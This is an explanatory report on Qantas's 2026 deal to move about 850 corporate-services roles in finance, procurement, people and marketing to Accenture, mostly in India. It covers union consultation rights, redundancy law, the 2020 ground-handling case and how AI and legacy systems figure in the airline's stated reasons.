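# Qantas's 2026 plan to move corporate services to Accenture in India

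## What did Qantas announce in November 2026?

Qantas is Australia's largest airline. The Qantas Group, which also includes the budget carrier Jetstar, employs about 28,000 people in Australia and has its head office in the Sydney suburb of Mascot. In the financial year to June 2026 it earned A$25.5 billion in revenue and a net profit of about A$1.3 billion. Profit fell by roughly a fifth from the year before, and expensive jet fuel reduced it by A$420 million, according to The Queenslander's *Qantas to slash hundreds of jobs, send roles overseas* (2026), a story from the national news agency AAP.

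Accenture is a consulting and technology company with headquarters in Dublin. Clients also pay it to do office work, such as processing invoices, that their own staff would otherwise do. The supermarket chain Coles was already buying back-office services from Accenture when it agreed in August 2026 to hand over more work, according to AAP's *Coles to offshore hundreds of jobs in Accenture deal*.

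On Tuesday 10 November 2026 Qantas announced a multi-year partnership with Accenture, and its chief executive, Vanessa Hudson, emailed staff about it. The plan affects about 850 roles in corporate services. Accenture will do most of the transferred work in India and some in Australia, and Qantas expects the first changes to be in place by mid-2027, according to Xinhua's *Qantas says 850 jobs to be affected by outsourcing deal* (2026). The first wave covers finance, procurement, human resources and marketing. Pilots and flight attendants are unlikely to be affected, according to The New Daily's *Union slams 'chilling' Qantas decision to cut 850 jobs* (2026).

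Press reports in August had already described a plan called Project iQ that could send up to 1,000 roles to India, and Qantas had replied that it was in early discussions and had made no decisions, according to Information Age's *Qantas denies 1,000 job outsourcing reports*.

### Outsourcing and offshoring

The plan combines outsourcing and offshoring, which companies can also do separately. A company outsources work when it pays another company to do what its own employees did. It offshores work when it moves that work to another country, whether to its own staff there or to a supplier's.

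Qantas has outsourced work before without moving it overseas. In 2020 it outsourced the work of baggage handlers, ramp workers and cabin cleaners at airports from Sydney to Alice Springs, as RNZ (2020) reported. That work went to a different employer but stayed in Australia because it had to be done at the airports. National Australia Bank is an example of offshoring without outsourcing. It said in May that it would hire another 1,000 staff at offices in Vietnam and India, according to The Nightly's *Hundreds of Qantas jobs bound for India as outsourcing talks begin*.

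Under the 2026 plan, Qantas will outsource all of the transferred work and offshore most of it. Qantas has promised that some work will stay in Australia, but this does not guarantee that any current staff will keep doing it, because an accounts clerk in Sydney could lose their job to an Accenture team in the same city. If Qantas had wanted only cheaper labour, it could in principle have opened its own office in India. It chose a supplier instead, and the supplier's margin has to come out of whatever the move saves.

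### The 850 affected roles

Qantas uses "affected roles" to mean positions that the plan will change or remove. The number of people it dismisses could be a good deal lower than the number of affected roles. Hudson told staff that the company had not yet determined individual outcomes and would consult employees first. Qantas may redeploy some people to other roles in the group. Others will be made redundant, which in Australian law means that their job ends because the employer no longer needs anyone to do it. Some will presumably leave by choice during the rollout, which will last several years.

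Much of the first-day coverage passed over the difference between affected jobs and dismissals. The Queenslander reported that Qantas planned to "axe nearly 1000 jobs", partly through "mass redundancies", although the same story included Hudson's remark that individual outcomes were still open. Australian Aviation's *Qantas HQ to outsource 850 jobs to Accenture* (2026), based on an internal memo, reported that Qantas intended to remove 850 local jobs from its Mascot head office. That may turn out to be nearly right about positions, because a job that goes to Accenture has left Qantas whatever happens to the person who held it. The word "affected" was convenient for Qantas because it could announce a large round number without committing itself to any figure for dismissals.

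Qantas also has not said how many people it expects to redeploy. Hudson mentioned new roles in Australia, and the company says it will hire thousands more people there, on top of the thousands of operational roles it has already added. Novaknown's blog post *Qantas Hands 850 Office Jobs to Accenture's Teams in India* (2026) objects that operational roles are frontline jobs, while the plan affects finance and marketing staff. Such hiring can keep the group's total headcount up while doing little for a procurement analyst. The Nightly reported that, while the Accenture talks were still going on, a spokesman promised more than 400 roles at Qantas's new technology hub in Adelaide. Those jobs are closer to office work, but they are more than 1,000 kilometres from Mascot, and the Australian Services Union (ASU), which represents the affected staff, says most of them are based in Sydney.

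Qantas puts the 850 roles at about 3% of its Australian workforce of 28,000. But that workforce includes pilots, cabin crew, engineers and airport staff, whose work Accenture is not taking over. The 850 roles would be a much larger share of the corporate teams alone.

Only the first wave of job cuts has a date. Hudson wrote in an email that the rest would go "over coming years", according to International Business Times' *Qantas to Cut 850 Corporate Jobs and Move Roles Offshore* (2026). The summary of Gulf News' *Qantas to cut 850 jobs as it rushes to keep pace* (2026), a story from the agency AFP, wrongly gives 2027 as the deadline for all 850 job cuts.

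### The two parts of the deal

Accenture has taken on two different tasks, and most of the argument about the plan turns on how they relate.

One is to modernise Qantas's back-end systems, processes and data, the technology that passengers never see. Hudson told staff that the airline runs on more than 1,000 legacy applications, older software that is still in use and often hard to connect to newer systems. Accenture will invest upfront in the airline's data platforms, according to Novaknown. Qantas says it already invests more than A$1 billion a year in technology, a figure that also appears in Information Age's *Qantas to axe 850 jobs in AI overhaul* (2026).

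Accenture's other task is to take over some of the corporate services. Its employees, "mostly" in India, will do work that Qantas's employees do now. Qantas says that automation and AI will transform the services further "in time", but has not said when.

A company can move work to India without modernising its systems, because accountants there can log in to the same old software that accountants in Sydney use. It can also modernise without moving the work. In 2015 Etihad Airways, the Abu Dhabi carrier, hired Accenture to streamline its human resources, finance and procurement, three of the four functions in Qantas's first wave. Zawya (2015) reported that Accenture would advise on those functions, help install new software from the German company SAP to support them, and set up a software testing centre in Abu Dhabi within Etihad's existing operations. Accenture would also work alongside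 Etihad's employees and pass its knowledge on to them. The software of 2015 could automate far less than today's, but Etihad announced terms for improving the departments, not for handing them over.

A good reason for one part of the Qantas deal is not necessarily a reason for the other. Anyone who has worked with badly connected software will understand why a company would replace it, but putting a finance team in India needs further justification.

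There may be a commercial argument of this kind. Accenture will presumably want to recover its upfront investment, perhaps through the fees for the services it takes over. In that case the second part of the deal helps to pay for the first, and Qantas may have got better terms on its modernisation because it also handed over the office work. The two parts also overlap in practice, since Hudson told staff that the companies would redesign and simplify the corporate functions together. Qantas has not made enough public to show how tightly the contract binds the two parts.

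### What Qantas has not disclosed

Qantas has kept nearly all of the commercial terms to itself. The main gaps are these:

- The value of the contract, meaning what Qantas will pay Accenture.
- The savings that Qantas expects.
- The size of Accenture's upfront investment.
- The split between India and Australia, beyond the words "mostly" and "some".
- How many of the 850 roles will go to other people and how many to software. International Business Times noted that neither company had said.

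The last item probably needs a third category. According to the memo that Australian Aviation saw, Qantas wants to "simplify" parts of its corporate function and "reduce duplication". If two teams prepare the same report and one stops, a role disappears without moving to India or being replaced by software. Accenture could therefore need fewer than 850 people for the transferred work even before it automates anything.

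Some of this reticence is reasonable. Qantas cannot give a final number of redundancies before it has consulted staff, and even the two companies may be guessing at the balance between people and software several years from now. These reasons don't apply to the contract value or the expected savings, which Qantas must surely have estimated before it signed. Companies do publish such figures. The telecommunications company Telstra's joint venture with Accenture has a stated value of A$700 million and a stated term of seven years, as Maguire (2026) reported in *Qantas, Coles turn to Accenture for AI push and offshore jobs* for the news service MLex. Qantas itself estimated in 2020 that outsourcing its ground handling could save about A$100 million a year, according to RNZ. That is roughly A$40,000 a year for each of the roughly 2,500 jobs in that plan, and nobody outside the two companies can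 make even this rough calculation for the 2026 deal.

Qantas shares rose 6.34% to A$9.90 on the day of the announcement, although Novaknown points out that cheaper oil, which lowers an airline's fuel bill, contributed to the rise. With oil also affecting the share price and no savings figure available, the rise is poor evidence of what the deal is worth.

Qantas described the partnership as "multi-year" in its statement. On the afternoon of the announcement, International Business Times reported that the contract would run for seven years, attributing this to Qantas but quoting no one and naming no document. The AI Weekly alert that Novaknown cites for the undisclosed terms also describes a seven-year deal. The reports by Xinhua, The Queenslander and Information Age, which drew on Qantas's statement or Hudson's email, do not give a number of years.

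A Qantas spokesperson may have given the figure to a reporter, or someone may have confused the deal with Telstra's, which does run for seven years and which Maguire had compared with the Qantas talks in August. Neither explanation is proven, and "multi-year" is the safer description until Qantas or Accenture confirms a term. The length matters because a longer contract gives Accenture more time to recover its investment and to replace its own staff in India with software.

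## Which functions are moving, and what work do they do?

The first phase will move some of the work of four departments: finance, procurement, people (Qantas's name for human resources) and marketing. Times of Oman's *Qantas Airways to outsource 850 head-office jobs to Accenture* (2026), a story from the Indian news agency ANI, quotes Hudson as telling staff that "some of the services in these areas" would go to Accenture. Qantas has not said which services will move or how many of the 850 roles are in each department. The ASU has asked it for the number and types of jobs involved.

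Information Age appears to have misread Hudson's sentence when it described a much bigger transfer, in which Accenture's teams in India would deliver "most" of Qantas's back-office functions. In that sentence, "some" describes how much work Accenture will take over, and "mostly" describes how much of that work its Indian teams will do. Xinhua's account of the company statement has the same structure. Hudson's own wording is the better evidence, although "some" could still mean a large part of a department.

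Qantas calls this a first phase, which implies that there will be others, but it has named no functions for them. In August, The Nightly understood that Qantas had identified roles in finance, marketing, human resources and "other administrative jobs" as possibly suited to outsourcing. Information Age, citing the Australian Financial Review, gave an almost identical list. Neither list named procurement, so at least one department came out of the "other" category between August and November. Legal or technology staff could be next (Coles's deal with Accenture includes technology), but that is a guess. Information Age reported that the 850 jobs would go over the coming years, so the later phases are presumably part of the same 850.

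The reports also differ slightly on location. Australian Aviation placed all 850 jobs at the Mascot head office, while Angus McFarland, the ASU's secretary in New South Wales, said the union believed most of them were there. Qantas has published no breakdown. If the union is right, hundreds of people with similar skills will be looking for other roles in the same building at about the same time, which makes redeployment harder than the group's size suggests.

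The New Daily said pilots and flight attendants were unlikely to be affected. It gave no source, but the statement is consistent with the four departments involved. Crew may still notice the change. If payroll moves, for example, a flight attendant whose pay is missing an overnight allowance might have to raise it with someone at Accenture.

### What the four departments do

Qantas has not published a list of tasks, so the descriptions below are based on general practice at large companies and airlines, and the contract may differ. Outsourcing suppliers generally want high-volume work that follows written rules and can be done entirely on a computer. Their clients tend to keep decisions that commit large sums or depend on personal relationships.

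**Finance.** Much of a finance department's work is processing, such as paying suppliers, reimbursing staff expenses and checking the company's records against the bank's. Airlines also sell tickets months before the flight, so their accountants have to treat each fare as money owed to the customer until departure, when it becomes revenue. If one leg of the trip is on another airline, they also have to work out that airline's share. A big carrier makes a huge number of these entries under fixed rules, so they are an obvious thing to outsource. Companies usually keep budgeting and borrowing in-house, and an airline would normally keep its decisions about fuel hedging (fixing part of the fuel price in advance). The directors also remain responsible for the published accounts, whoever does the bookkeeping.

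**Procurement** staff buy what the company uses, from uniforms to laptops. When a manager asks for something, a clerk checks the request against existing contracts and issues a purchase order, the document that commits the company to buy at a stated price. Someone then follows up on the delivery. An outsourcing firm can do all of this, but the client normally decides which suppliers to depend on and negotiates the large contracts.

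Corporate services are harder to separate from operations at an airline than at an insurer. A person ordering printer paper and a person ordering a brake part for a grounded aircraft are both doing procurement, but a day's delay matters far more for the brake part. Qantas has not said whether the buyers of aircraft parts are in scope, and they may well be part of the engineering division. Qantas will also need someone at Mascot to check Accenture's work and query its bills, since Accenture cannot sensibly do that itself.

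**People.** Human resources staff run the payroll, answer questions about leave, arrange interviews and issue employment contracts. Payroll follows many rules because pilots, cabin crew and engineers work under different agreements with different allowances. If a supplier misreads an agreement and underpays staff, Qantas still owes them the money as their employer.

Industrial relations, meaning negotiation with unions, nearly always stays with the client. It would be strange for Qantas to outsource it while consulting unions about this plan. Senior planning work is also a poor fit for a supplier's processing team. For example, the Head of People and Transformation role that Qantas advertised involves enterprise planning, budget leadership and board papers, and requires at least 12 years' experience.

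**Marketing.** The routine part is production. Once a campaign exists, someone has to resize the advertisement for dozens of screens and posters, build the emails to frequent flyers, update the website and report how many people clicked. AI systems can now do much of this from a brief, including making the images. Companies usually keep control of the brand, the marketing budget and the choice of campaigns.

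Creative work does not necessarily stay in-house, though. In March, Qantas chose Droga5 ANZ, an agency within Accenture's marketing arm Accenture Song, to lead the creative work for Project Sunrise, its planned non-stop flights from Australia's east coast to London and New York. AdNews' *Droga5 ANZ wins Qantas 'Project Sunrise' creative account* (2026) also reports that Qantas hires from a roster of agencies, project by project. So Accenture was already doing some of Qantas's most visible marketing. In marketing, at least, whether a job is routine or creative is a poor guide to whether it is at risk. A coordinator who passes instructions between the brand team and the agencies may be more at risk than the task list suggests, particularly if Accenture ends up doing work on both sides.

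The University of Sydney's *Australia risks losing its corporate brain to offshoring* (2026), published five months before the Qantas announcement, argues that the work leaving Australian companies is not peripheral, and that firms are "globalising key parts of their corporate brain". Nobody can test this against Qantas until it says which services are moving. The argument deserves attention even if the work is routine, because finance managers often start out by processing transactions, where they learn which suppliers overcharge and which departments don't file their paperwork. A company that outsources all its junior work has to find its next generation of managers somewhere else.

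### One invoice from receipt to payment

Suppose a laundry washes towels for a Qantas lounge and sends a monthly invoice for 10,000 towels at A$1.20 each, or A$12,000 before tax. The example is invented, and its steps are typical of a large company.

| Step | What happens | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Receipt | The laundry emails a PDF, and its details go into the finance system | AI, which can read an invoice in almost any layout |
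| Basic checks | The system confirms that the laundry is an approved supplier and that Qantas has not already paid this invoice | Fixed rules in ordinary software |
| Matching | The system compares the invoice with the purchase order and with the lounge's record of deliveries | Fixed rules, provided the records exist |
| Mismatch | Someone finds out why the numbers differ | AI for most of the investigation, a person for disputed cases |
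| Coding | The cost goes to the right account and the right team's budget | AI, with a person checking unusual items |
| Approval | A manager with authority to spend that amount agrees to pay | A person |
| Payment | The system adds the invoice to the next batch, and a member of staff releases the money | Fixed rules for the batch, a person for the release |

If everything matches, nobody needs to handle the invoice before the manager approves it. Software could do this checking long before the current generation of AI, at least for invoices in a standard electronic format.

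Invoices that don't match cost more to process. Say the lounge recorded only 9,400 towels, which leaves A$720 in dispute. A clerk might email the lounge, discover that the night shift forgot to log a delivery, and pay in full. Or the clerk might find that the laundry counted a load twice and ask for a credit. For a long time, this kind of investigation was a good reason to employ people in accounts departments. An AI agent can now do most of it by searching the emails and delivery records, checking the price in the contract, writing to the laundry and recommending what to pay.

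To do so, the agent needs access to the records. If the deliveries are in one old application and the contract is in another, and nothing connects them, somebody has to build the connection or keep looking things up by hand. The more than 1,000 legacy applications Hudson described are therefore a practical obstacle. They slow down a clerk in Bengaluru as much as a clerk in Mascot, but a clerk can still log in to both systems and ring the lounge.

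A model could easily recommend that Qantas pay its laundry supplier, and some companies let software approve small matched invoices on its own. For larger amounts, they generally want a named employee to be accountable for the payment. They also have one person approve a bill and another release the payment, to make fraud harder. Fraudsters often email a company in a supplier's name with "new" bank details, and the usual defence is to phone the supplier on a number already on file.

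Under a typical outsourcing contract, Accenture would handle the invoice from receipt to coding and prepare the payment batch. The lounge manager would still approve the bill and answer the question about the missing 600 towels, which would now come from someone who has never seen the lounge. Qantas would therefore still do some of the work of paying an invoice after the role has gone, and a poor handover could increase that work.

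### What can happen to an affected role

The people who handle that invoice now have jobs that could go one of three ways.

If a role moves to an Accenture team in India, the supplier normally first has its staff watch the existing team, write down each task and do the work under supervision for a while, so employees can end up training their replacements. Prokerala's *Qantas to cut 850 jobs, shift roles to India* (2026), a story from the Indian news agency IANS, gives mid-2027 as the start of the restructuring. Qantas expects the first changes to be in place by then, which would require the handover to start some months earlier.

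Some roles may also stay in Australia under Accenture, but Qantas has not disclosed how many or which. These are probably roles that need Australian office hours, detailed knowledge of local employment law or regular meetings at Mascot. For example, a payroll job that requires knowledge of the cabin crew agreements is more likely to stay than a job entering invoices. Even if a role stays, Accenture may fill it with its own staff.

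Or the role may disappear, since the memo that Australian Aviation saw also includes plans to "simplify" and "reduce duplication". Qantas could do that without Accenture or AI. Prokerala links the reduction in duplication to later automation and AI, while Australian Aviation, working from the memo, links it to the job reductions in the four departments. Both may be true, since better software makes it easier to merge two teams. But the memo is closer to the source, and nothing Australian Aviation quotes from it indicates that the simplification depends on AI being introduced first.

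In a separate and much smaller round in February, Qantas cut 30 roles at Mascot to "simplify" its management structure. Croft (2026), in *Qantas denies replacing head office jobs with AI*, reported that the ASU said it had been told AI would replace those roles, and that the airline denied this. The same dispute over what "simplify" means is likely to recur with the 850 roles, because a reorganisation and new software often arrive together and either can be given as the reason for a job loss.

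"Affected" could also include people who stay at Qantas in a changed job. For example, a finance manager who used to supervise six clerks in Sydney might instead supervise a contract with Accenture. The number of these jobs depends partly on how closely Qantas wants to monitor Accenture's work.

Qantas said that Accenture's Indian teams would do most of the *transferred work*. Several reports claimed that most of the affected roles will go to India, but that doesn't follow, because the roles will have different outcomes. To use an invented breakdown, if Qantas abolished 250 of the 850 roles and transferred the other 600, 350 of them to India, then India would have 58% of the transferred roles but only 41% of the affected ones. The real share of affected roles going to India could easily be above half, but Qantas hasn't said that it is.

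## What had Qantas told its staff, and what must it do before anyone loses a job?

The Australian Financial Review reported in early August 2026 that Qantas was in "advanced" talks with Accenture and that Project iQ could send up to 1,000 roles to India. The Nightly reported that Rachel Yangoyan, the airline's chief technology, AI and transformation officer, was in charge, and that the aims were to cut costs and bring in more AI.

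*Qantas moves to quell offshoring speculation* (Nelson, 2026) reported that Qantas confirmed the talks but said they were at an early stage and it had made no decisions. The rest of the statement was mostly about hiring in Australia. Information Age wrote that Qantas had denied job losses were likely, but the statement it quoted contains no such denial.

The firmer denial came second-hand from Scott Cowen, the ASU's assistant national secretary, who said Qantas had told the union that "there is no plan to offshore any Australian jobs". Cowen welcomed this, called it a commitment, and said that breaking it would be a deep breach of trust.

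The ASU had been worried about this for a while. When its members voted for a new pay deal in December 2025, Cowen warned that the union would not stand by while Qantas outsourced and offshored jobs (Doraisamy, 2025, *‘Significant’ pay rise secured for frontline Qantas staff*). In May, Cowen wrote to Hudson to ask about the airline's AI strategy after Hudson talked about AI and cost reduction at an investor conference (Nelson, 2026, *Union demands answers on Qantas AI plans*).

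### The dispute over assurances

On 10 November the ASU accused Qantas of breaking its word. "Qantas told us directly there was no plan to offshore any jobs," Cowen said, according to Information Age. The union demanded that the airline "keep its commitment" and explain what had changed, according to Australian Aviation's *‘Keep your word’* (2026).

Novaknown reports a narrower claim from Cowen, that Qantas had told the union "there was no plan for 1,000 jobs to be offshored". It also reports Qantas's reply that it had "never given assurances to the union that some jobs wouldn't move offshore".

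The number matters because the final plan affects 850 roles. If Qantas told the union only that it had no plan to offshore 1,000 jobs, that was probably accurate. If it said it had no plan to offshore any jobs while it was discussing doing so with Accenture, the statement was true only in the sense that nobody had approved the plan yet.

The broad version is better supported. Cowen used it in August and again on the day of the announcement, and several outlets quoted it. Novaknown gives no source for the narrower quotation and takes the Qantas reply from another website, Aviation A2Z.

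Both sides may be telling the truth. Qantas can deny giving an assurance about the future without denying that someone there said it had "no plan" at the time. The word "commitment" came from the ASU. But the union told reporters throughout August that it had been given this information, and Qantas did not correct it in any of the statements that Nelson, The Nightly and Information Age carried. A letter or a note of the meeting would settle what Qantas said, but neither side seems to have published one. On the public evidence, the ASU has a good complaint that Qantas was not candid and a weaker one that it broke a promise.

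Even a clear verbal promise might have been hard to enforce. The union's stronger rights are in legislation and in its written agreement with Qantas.

### Which employees the agreement covers

The Fair Work Act 2009 sets minimum conditions for most Australian employees. Many also work under an award, which sets minimum conditions for an industry or occupation, or an enterprise agreement, which an employer negotiates with its workforce. The Fair Work Commission, the national workplace tribunal, has to approve each agreement.

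The ASU's current agreement with Qantas, Agreement 13, took effect on 4 February 2026 and has a nominal expiry date of 30 June 2029, according to the Fair Work Commission. The clauses described below come from the previous agreement, the Fair Work Commission's *Australian Services Union (Qantas Airways Limited) Agreement 12* (2023). Such clauses often carry over from one agreement to the next, but some details may have changed.

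Agreement 12 covers only some head office staff. It covers nine grades of what it calls airline officers, wherever they work. Above those grades, it covers senior professionals only in listed operational areas such as airports, freight and engineering. The list includes learning and development, which may well be part of the people department, but not finance, procurement or marketing. So the agreement probably protects an accounts clerk at Mascot but not a senior finance analyst there.

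Qantas itself has had trouble applying this boundary. In February 2019 it told the workplace regulator that the agreement then in force might cover some employees Qantas had treated as exempt, according to the Fair Work Ombudsman's *Enforceable Undertaking*. Employees outside the agreement have to rely on the Act, their own contract and any award that covers their job.

### Consultation begins after the decision

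Agreement 12 requires Qantas to consult about a major change once it "has made a definite decision" to introduce it. Qantas must then notify the ASU and the employees who may be affected, as early as practicable. It must also explain the change and its likely effects, discuss ways to avoid or reduce the harm, and promptly consider what they say. It can withhold confidential information, so the union probably has no right to see Accenture's prices. Awards commonly have a similar clause with the same trigger, as in the Fair Work Commission's published example (2024).

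The August statement therefore matters legally, because this clause did not require Qantas to consult until it had made a decision. Until then, it could negotiate the whole deal without the union. Qantas had clearly made a decision by 10 November. The ASU could argue that Qantas actually decided earlier and told it too late, but the union would probably need internal documents to prove the date.

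The late trigger also leaves less to discuss. Qantas still has to decide who will go, when, and whether there is another job for them, but it has already chosen Accenture. The ASU seems to allow for this in its aims. Angus McFarland told The New Daily that the union would try to "save as many jobs as possible".

Agreement 12 also requires Qantas, once it decides to make people redundant, to tell them and the ASU why, how many employees are likely to go and in which categories, and over what period. The union has already asked for the number and types of jobs. If Agreement 13 keeps this clause, Qantas will have to answer once it decides on redundancies.

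Before making anyone redundant against their will, Qantas must also discuss alternatives with the union, including redeployment, part-time work, unpaid leave and a call for volunteers. The agreement also allows job swaps, in which an employee who is happy to leave gives up a safe job to someone whose role is being cut.

The Act also requires an employer that decides to dismiss 15 or more people for economic, technological or structural reasons to notify Services Australia, the federal welfare agency, in writing before dismissing them. The employer must notify any union with members among them and give it an opportunity to discuss how to avoid the dismissals or limit the harm. Qantas does not need permission from the government or anyone else to go ahead.

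### Can consultation stop the outsourcing?

Consultation can change the details of the plan and slow it down, but the union cannot veto it. Qantas has to listen properly to the union's proposals but can then reject them.

If the ASU believes Qantas is not consulting genuinely, it can help employees take a dispute to the Commission. The Commission can mediate and, if either side asks, make a binding decision. But Agreement 12 prohibits the Commission from making interim or "status quo" orders, which would pause the plan during the dispute. A court could still order Qantas to pause the plan if Qantas was breaching the agreement, but that would probably only delay the plan until Qantas had consulted properly.

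The staff also cannot lawfully strike over it. The Act prohibits industrial action before an agreement's nominal expiry date. For Agreement 13, that date is June 2029, two years after Qantas expects the first changes to be in place. McFarland complained in February that Qantas had refused in the negotiations to include any protection against job losses due to AI, Croft reported. The deal gave members a 14% pay rise, and about 60% of those who voted supported it.

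The 30 job cuts at Mascot that month show how little time consultation can take. According to the union, managers took staff aside on a Wednesday and told them they had four weeks to find another job. Qantas told the ASU the same day and met it the following Monday. The Age's *Qantas and Union Clash Over Job Security in the AI Era* (2026) described the meeting as one about redeployment and redundancy payments, with the 30 roles already gone. The ASU threatened to go to the Commission unless Qantas backed away and began "genuine consultation".

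This time staff have much longer, since Qantas announced the plan more than six months before it expects the first changes to be in place. The ASU arranged to meet its members on the day of the announcement. Nobody appears to have reported a Commission dispute over the 850 roles by early December, which is not very surprising because Qantas has not yet said whose jobs will go.

### When a redundancy is genuine

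An employee who loses their job can claim unfair dismissal, usually within 21 days. (High earners cannot, unless an award or agreement covers them.) The claim fails if the redundancy was genuine, and the Act sets three conditions for that:

- The employer no longer needs anyone to do the job, because its operations have changed.
- It has consulted as the relevant award or agreement requires.
- It could not reasonably have redeployed the person within its own business or an associated company, which for Qantas would include Jetstar.

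Qantas could meet the first condition even though Accenture would be doing the same work. The Commission has generally accepted that a job is redundant when the employer no longer needs one of its own employees to do it, so outsourcing usually qualifies.

Qantas is more exposed on redeployment. Hudson promised it "where possible", which is close to the legal test, and an employee could challenge a dismissal by pointing to a suitable vacancy that Qantas never offered them. The High Court made such challenges easier in August 2025, in *Helensburgh Coal v Bartley*. The operator of a coal mine south of Sydney had dismissed some of its miners and kept its contractors, and the court held that the Commission could consider whether the operator should have given the miners the contractors' work. Qantas staff could try the same argument about contractors elsewhere in the group. It would be harder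 to use against the Accenture deal itself, because the Commission has to decide what was reasonable in the circumstances, which include a signed multi-year contract.

A new job in the group may pay less or be in another city. Under Agreement 12, someone who moves to a lower-paid position keeps their old pay for only six months. If the job is in another city, for example at the Adelaide technology hub, Qantas pays the normal transfer costs.

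### Redundancy pay

The agreement is generous to long-serving staff. It provides three weeks' pay for each of the first five years of service and four weeks' pay for each year after that, up to 95 weeks. Staff also get at least four weeks' notice.

| Completed years of service | Agreement 12 | Minimum under the Fair Work Act |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9 weeks' pay | 7 weeks' pay |
| 5 | 15 | 10 |
| 9 | 31 | 16 |
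| 12 | 43 | 12 |
| 25 | 95 | 12 |

(The statutory minimum falls after ten years because employees generally qualify for long service leave by then.)

A hypothetical employee who earns A$90,000 a year and has worked at Qantas for 12 years would receive about A$74,000 under the agreement and about A$21,000 under the Act. A senior analyst outside the agreement could leave with less than a junior colleague covered by it who started on the same day, unless the analyst's contract or a company policy provides more. These payments also give Qantas a financial reason to redeploy its longest-serving staff or wait for some of them to resign.

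An employee who receives notice of redundancy has four working days to ask for a review, and Qantas must complete it within two weeks. Redundant staff who meet the requirements also get preference for jobs that Qantas later advertises externally. Those who turned down a suitable redeployment have to wait a year.

### Does the Qantas Sale Act apply?

Parliament passed the Qantas Sale Act in 1992 so that the government could privatise the airline. The Act requires Qantas's constitution to keep the head office in Australia. The constitution must also keep Australia as the principal operational centre for Qantas's international flights, based on how the facilities it uses there compare with those it uses in any other country.

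The Act gives administration as one example of such facilities, so back-office work is relevant. But the comparison covers all the facilities together, including those for maintenance, training and flight operations, and moving several hundred office roles to India would not come close to changing the result. The head office will still be at Mascot, with fewer staff. The Act is not an obstacle unless the plan becomes enormously larger.

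### The 2020 ground-handling case

Qantas has lost a major outsourcing case before, though not for failing to consult. In August 2020, with most of its fleet grounded by the pandemic, it proposed to outsource ground handling at ten airports. It said it had not made a final decision and was talking to the workers and their unions, according to ABC News' *Qantas plans to cut another 2,500 ground crew jobs*. It let the employees bid to keep the work, rejected their bid in November, and went ahead with the outsourcing.

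The Transport Workers' Union sued under a part of the Act that prohibits an employer from harming employees to stop them exercising a workplace right. In this case, the rights were to bargain for a new agreement and to strike in support of it. The ground crew could not lawfully strike when Qantas made its decision, but they expected to be able to in 2021.

In these cases the employer has to prove its reasons. Qantas expected to save A$100 million a year, and Justice Michael Lee of the Federal Court of Australia accepted in 2021 that its commercial reasons were real. But Qantas had not disproved that heading off industrial action was also a substantial reason, and one substantial unlawful reason is enough to break the law. Qantas appealed to the High Court, arguing that the Act protected only rights the workers already had. The High Court unanimously rejected this argument in September 2023.

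Most accounts give the number of workers in the case as about 1,700, although Hudson apologised to 1,820 in Qantas' *Statement on Ground Handling Penalty Judgment* (2025). Qantas agreed to pay A$120 million in compensation, and in August 2025 the court added a penalty of A$90 million. The workers did not get their jobs back, because Lee had refused to order reinstatement. The total of A$210 million is roughly two years of the savings Qantas had forecast, so the outsourcing may have saved money overall even though it was unlawful.

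The ASU could bring a similar case, since the same law applies to office staff and Qantas would again have to prove its reasons. But it is harder to believe that Qantas outsourced this work to prevent a strike, because it had much less to fear from one. In 2020 the strikes were only months away, and baggage handlers can stop an airline from flying. The ASU's members cannot strike until mid-2029, and a walkout in accounts payable would be a nuisance but would not ground any aircraft. The High Court's ruling covers future rights, so the distant date doesn't rule out a claim.

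Saving money is not in itself an unlawful reason. The ASU would need grounds to think that someone at Qantas also wanted to weaken the union or avoid the next round of bargaining, and no public evidence suggests that. Any such evidence will be in the papers that Qantas's executives had in front of them when they approved the deal, and a court could order the company to produce those papers.

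## What reasons did Qantas give, and what part does AI play in them?

Hudson presented the deal mainly as a response to AI, both in Qantas's public statement on 10 November and in an email to staff the same day.

### Qantas's case

Hudson first cited the speed of change, calling it "unlike anything businesses have seen in generations", according to Gulf News. Hudson said leading organisations were already well advanced in using AI to change how they work, and that "standing still is not an option for us". In the email, Hudson also said AI was changing what customers expect and how people do their jobs, and called modernisation a "critical next step", according to The New Daily.

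Hudson does not seem to have named any of these leading organisations, but the worry is reasonable. AI agents can now do much of the work in a finance or human resources department. Qantas earns only about five cents of profit per dollar of revenue, so it would be at a noticeable disadvantage if other airlines cut the cost of this work and it did not.

Qantas's own systems make it harder to keep up. Hudson told staff that Qantas, like every airline, runs on technology built up over decades. Its more than 1,000 legacy applications "were not designed to work together and have become increasingly complex to maintain", according to the email quoted by Prokerala. Qantas spends A$1 billion or more on technology each year, about 4% of its revenue, but has not said how much of that goes on maintaining old software rather than replacing it.

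Qantas also reportedly cannot hire staff with data and AI skills fast enough. Its quoted statements are less specific. In August a spokesperson told HR Leader that the airline was exploring partnerships "that have the capability to support us", which implies that it lacks some capability. A skills shortage is still a plausible reason for the move, because replacing hundreds of connected applications takes many specialists for a few years and far fewer afterwards. A firm like Accenture can move these specialists from client to client, while an airline would have to recruit them and later find them other work.

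Finally, Hudson said the changes were about modernising the technology and "becoming more efficient, so we can keep investing in our customers". Qantas has many new aircraft to pay for. It is starting what it calls the largest fleet renewal in its history, and after adding 17 aircraft last financial year it expects up to 31 more this year, Gulf News reported.

### How old systems hold back AI in office work

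An AI agent that handles invoices needs clean records, access to each system involved and a standard process to follow. A company with this many legacy applications probably has trouble with all of these. (The examples below are invented, since Qantas has not described its systems in any detail.)

Old systems often hold different versions of the same fact. The finance system might list a laundry as "Harbour Linen Pty Ltd" and the procurement system as "Harbour Laundry", with a different bank account. An experienced clerk knows these are the same company, and an AI agent can usually work that out too. But the agent may have no way to tell which bank account is current, and even a very capable model can't look up a delivery that nobody recorded.

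Small error rates also add up. Suppose an agent needs five records to settle an invoice and each record is right 98% of the time. If the errors are independent, all five records are right for about 90% of invoices (0.98⁵), which leaves roughly 960 of every 10,000 invoices with at least one wrong record. Clerks face the same errors, but they often know from experience which records to distrust.

Access is partly a technical problem. Newer software usually has an interface that lets other programs request or change data. Many older applications have none, so the company has to build a connection or give the agent a login and let it work through the screens as an employee would. Current agents can write much of the connecting code. They can also work through the screens, though this is slower and less reliable than a proper connection. Old software is therefore a smaller obstacle to AI than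 it was a year or two ago, which slightly weakens Hudson's argument.

Each login that Qantas gives an agent is also a security risk. Information Age noted that a Qantas data breach in 2025 exposed the personal information of more than five million Australians.

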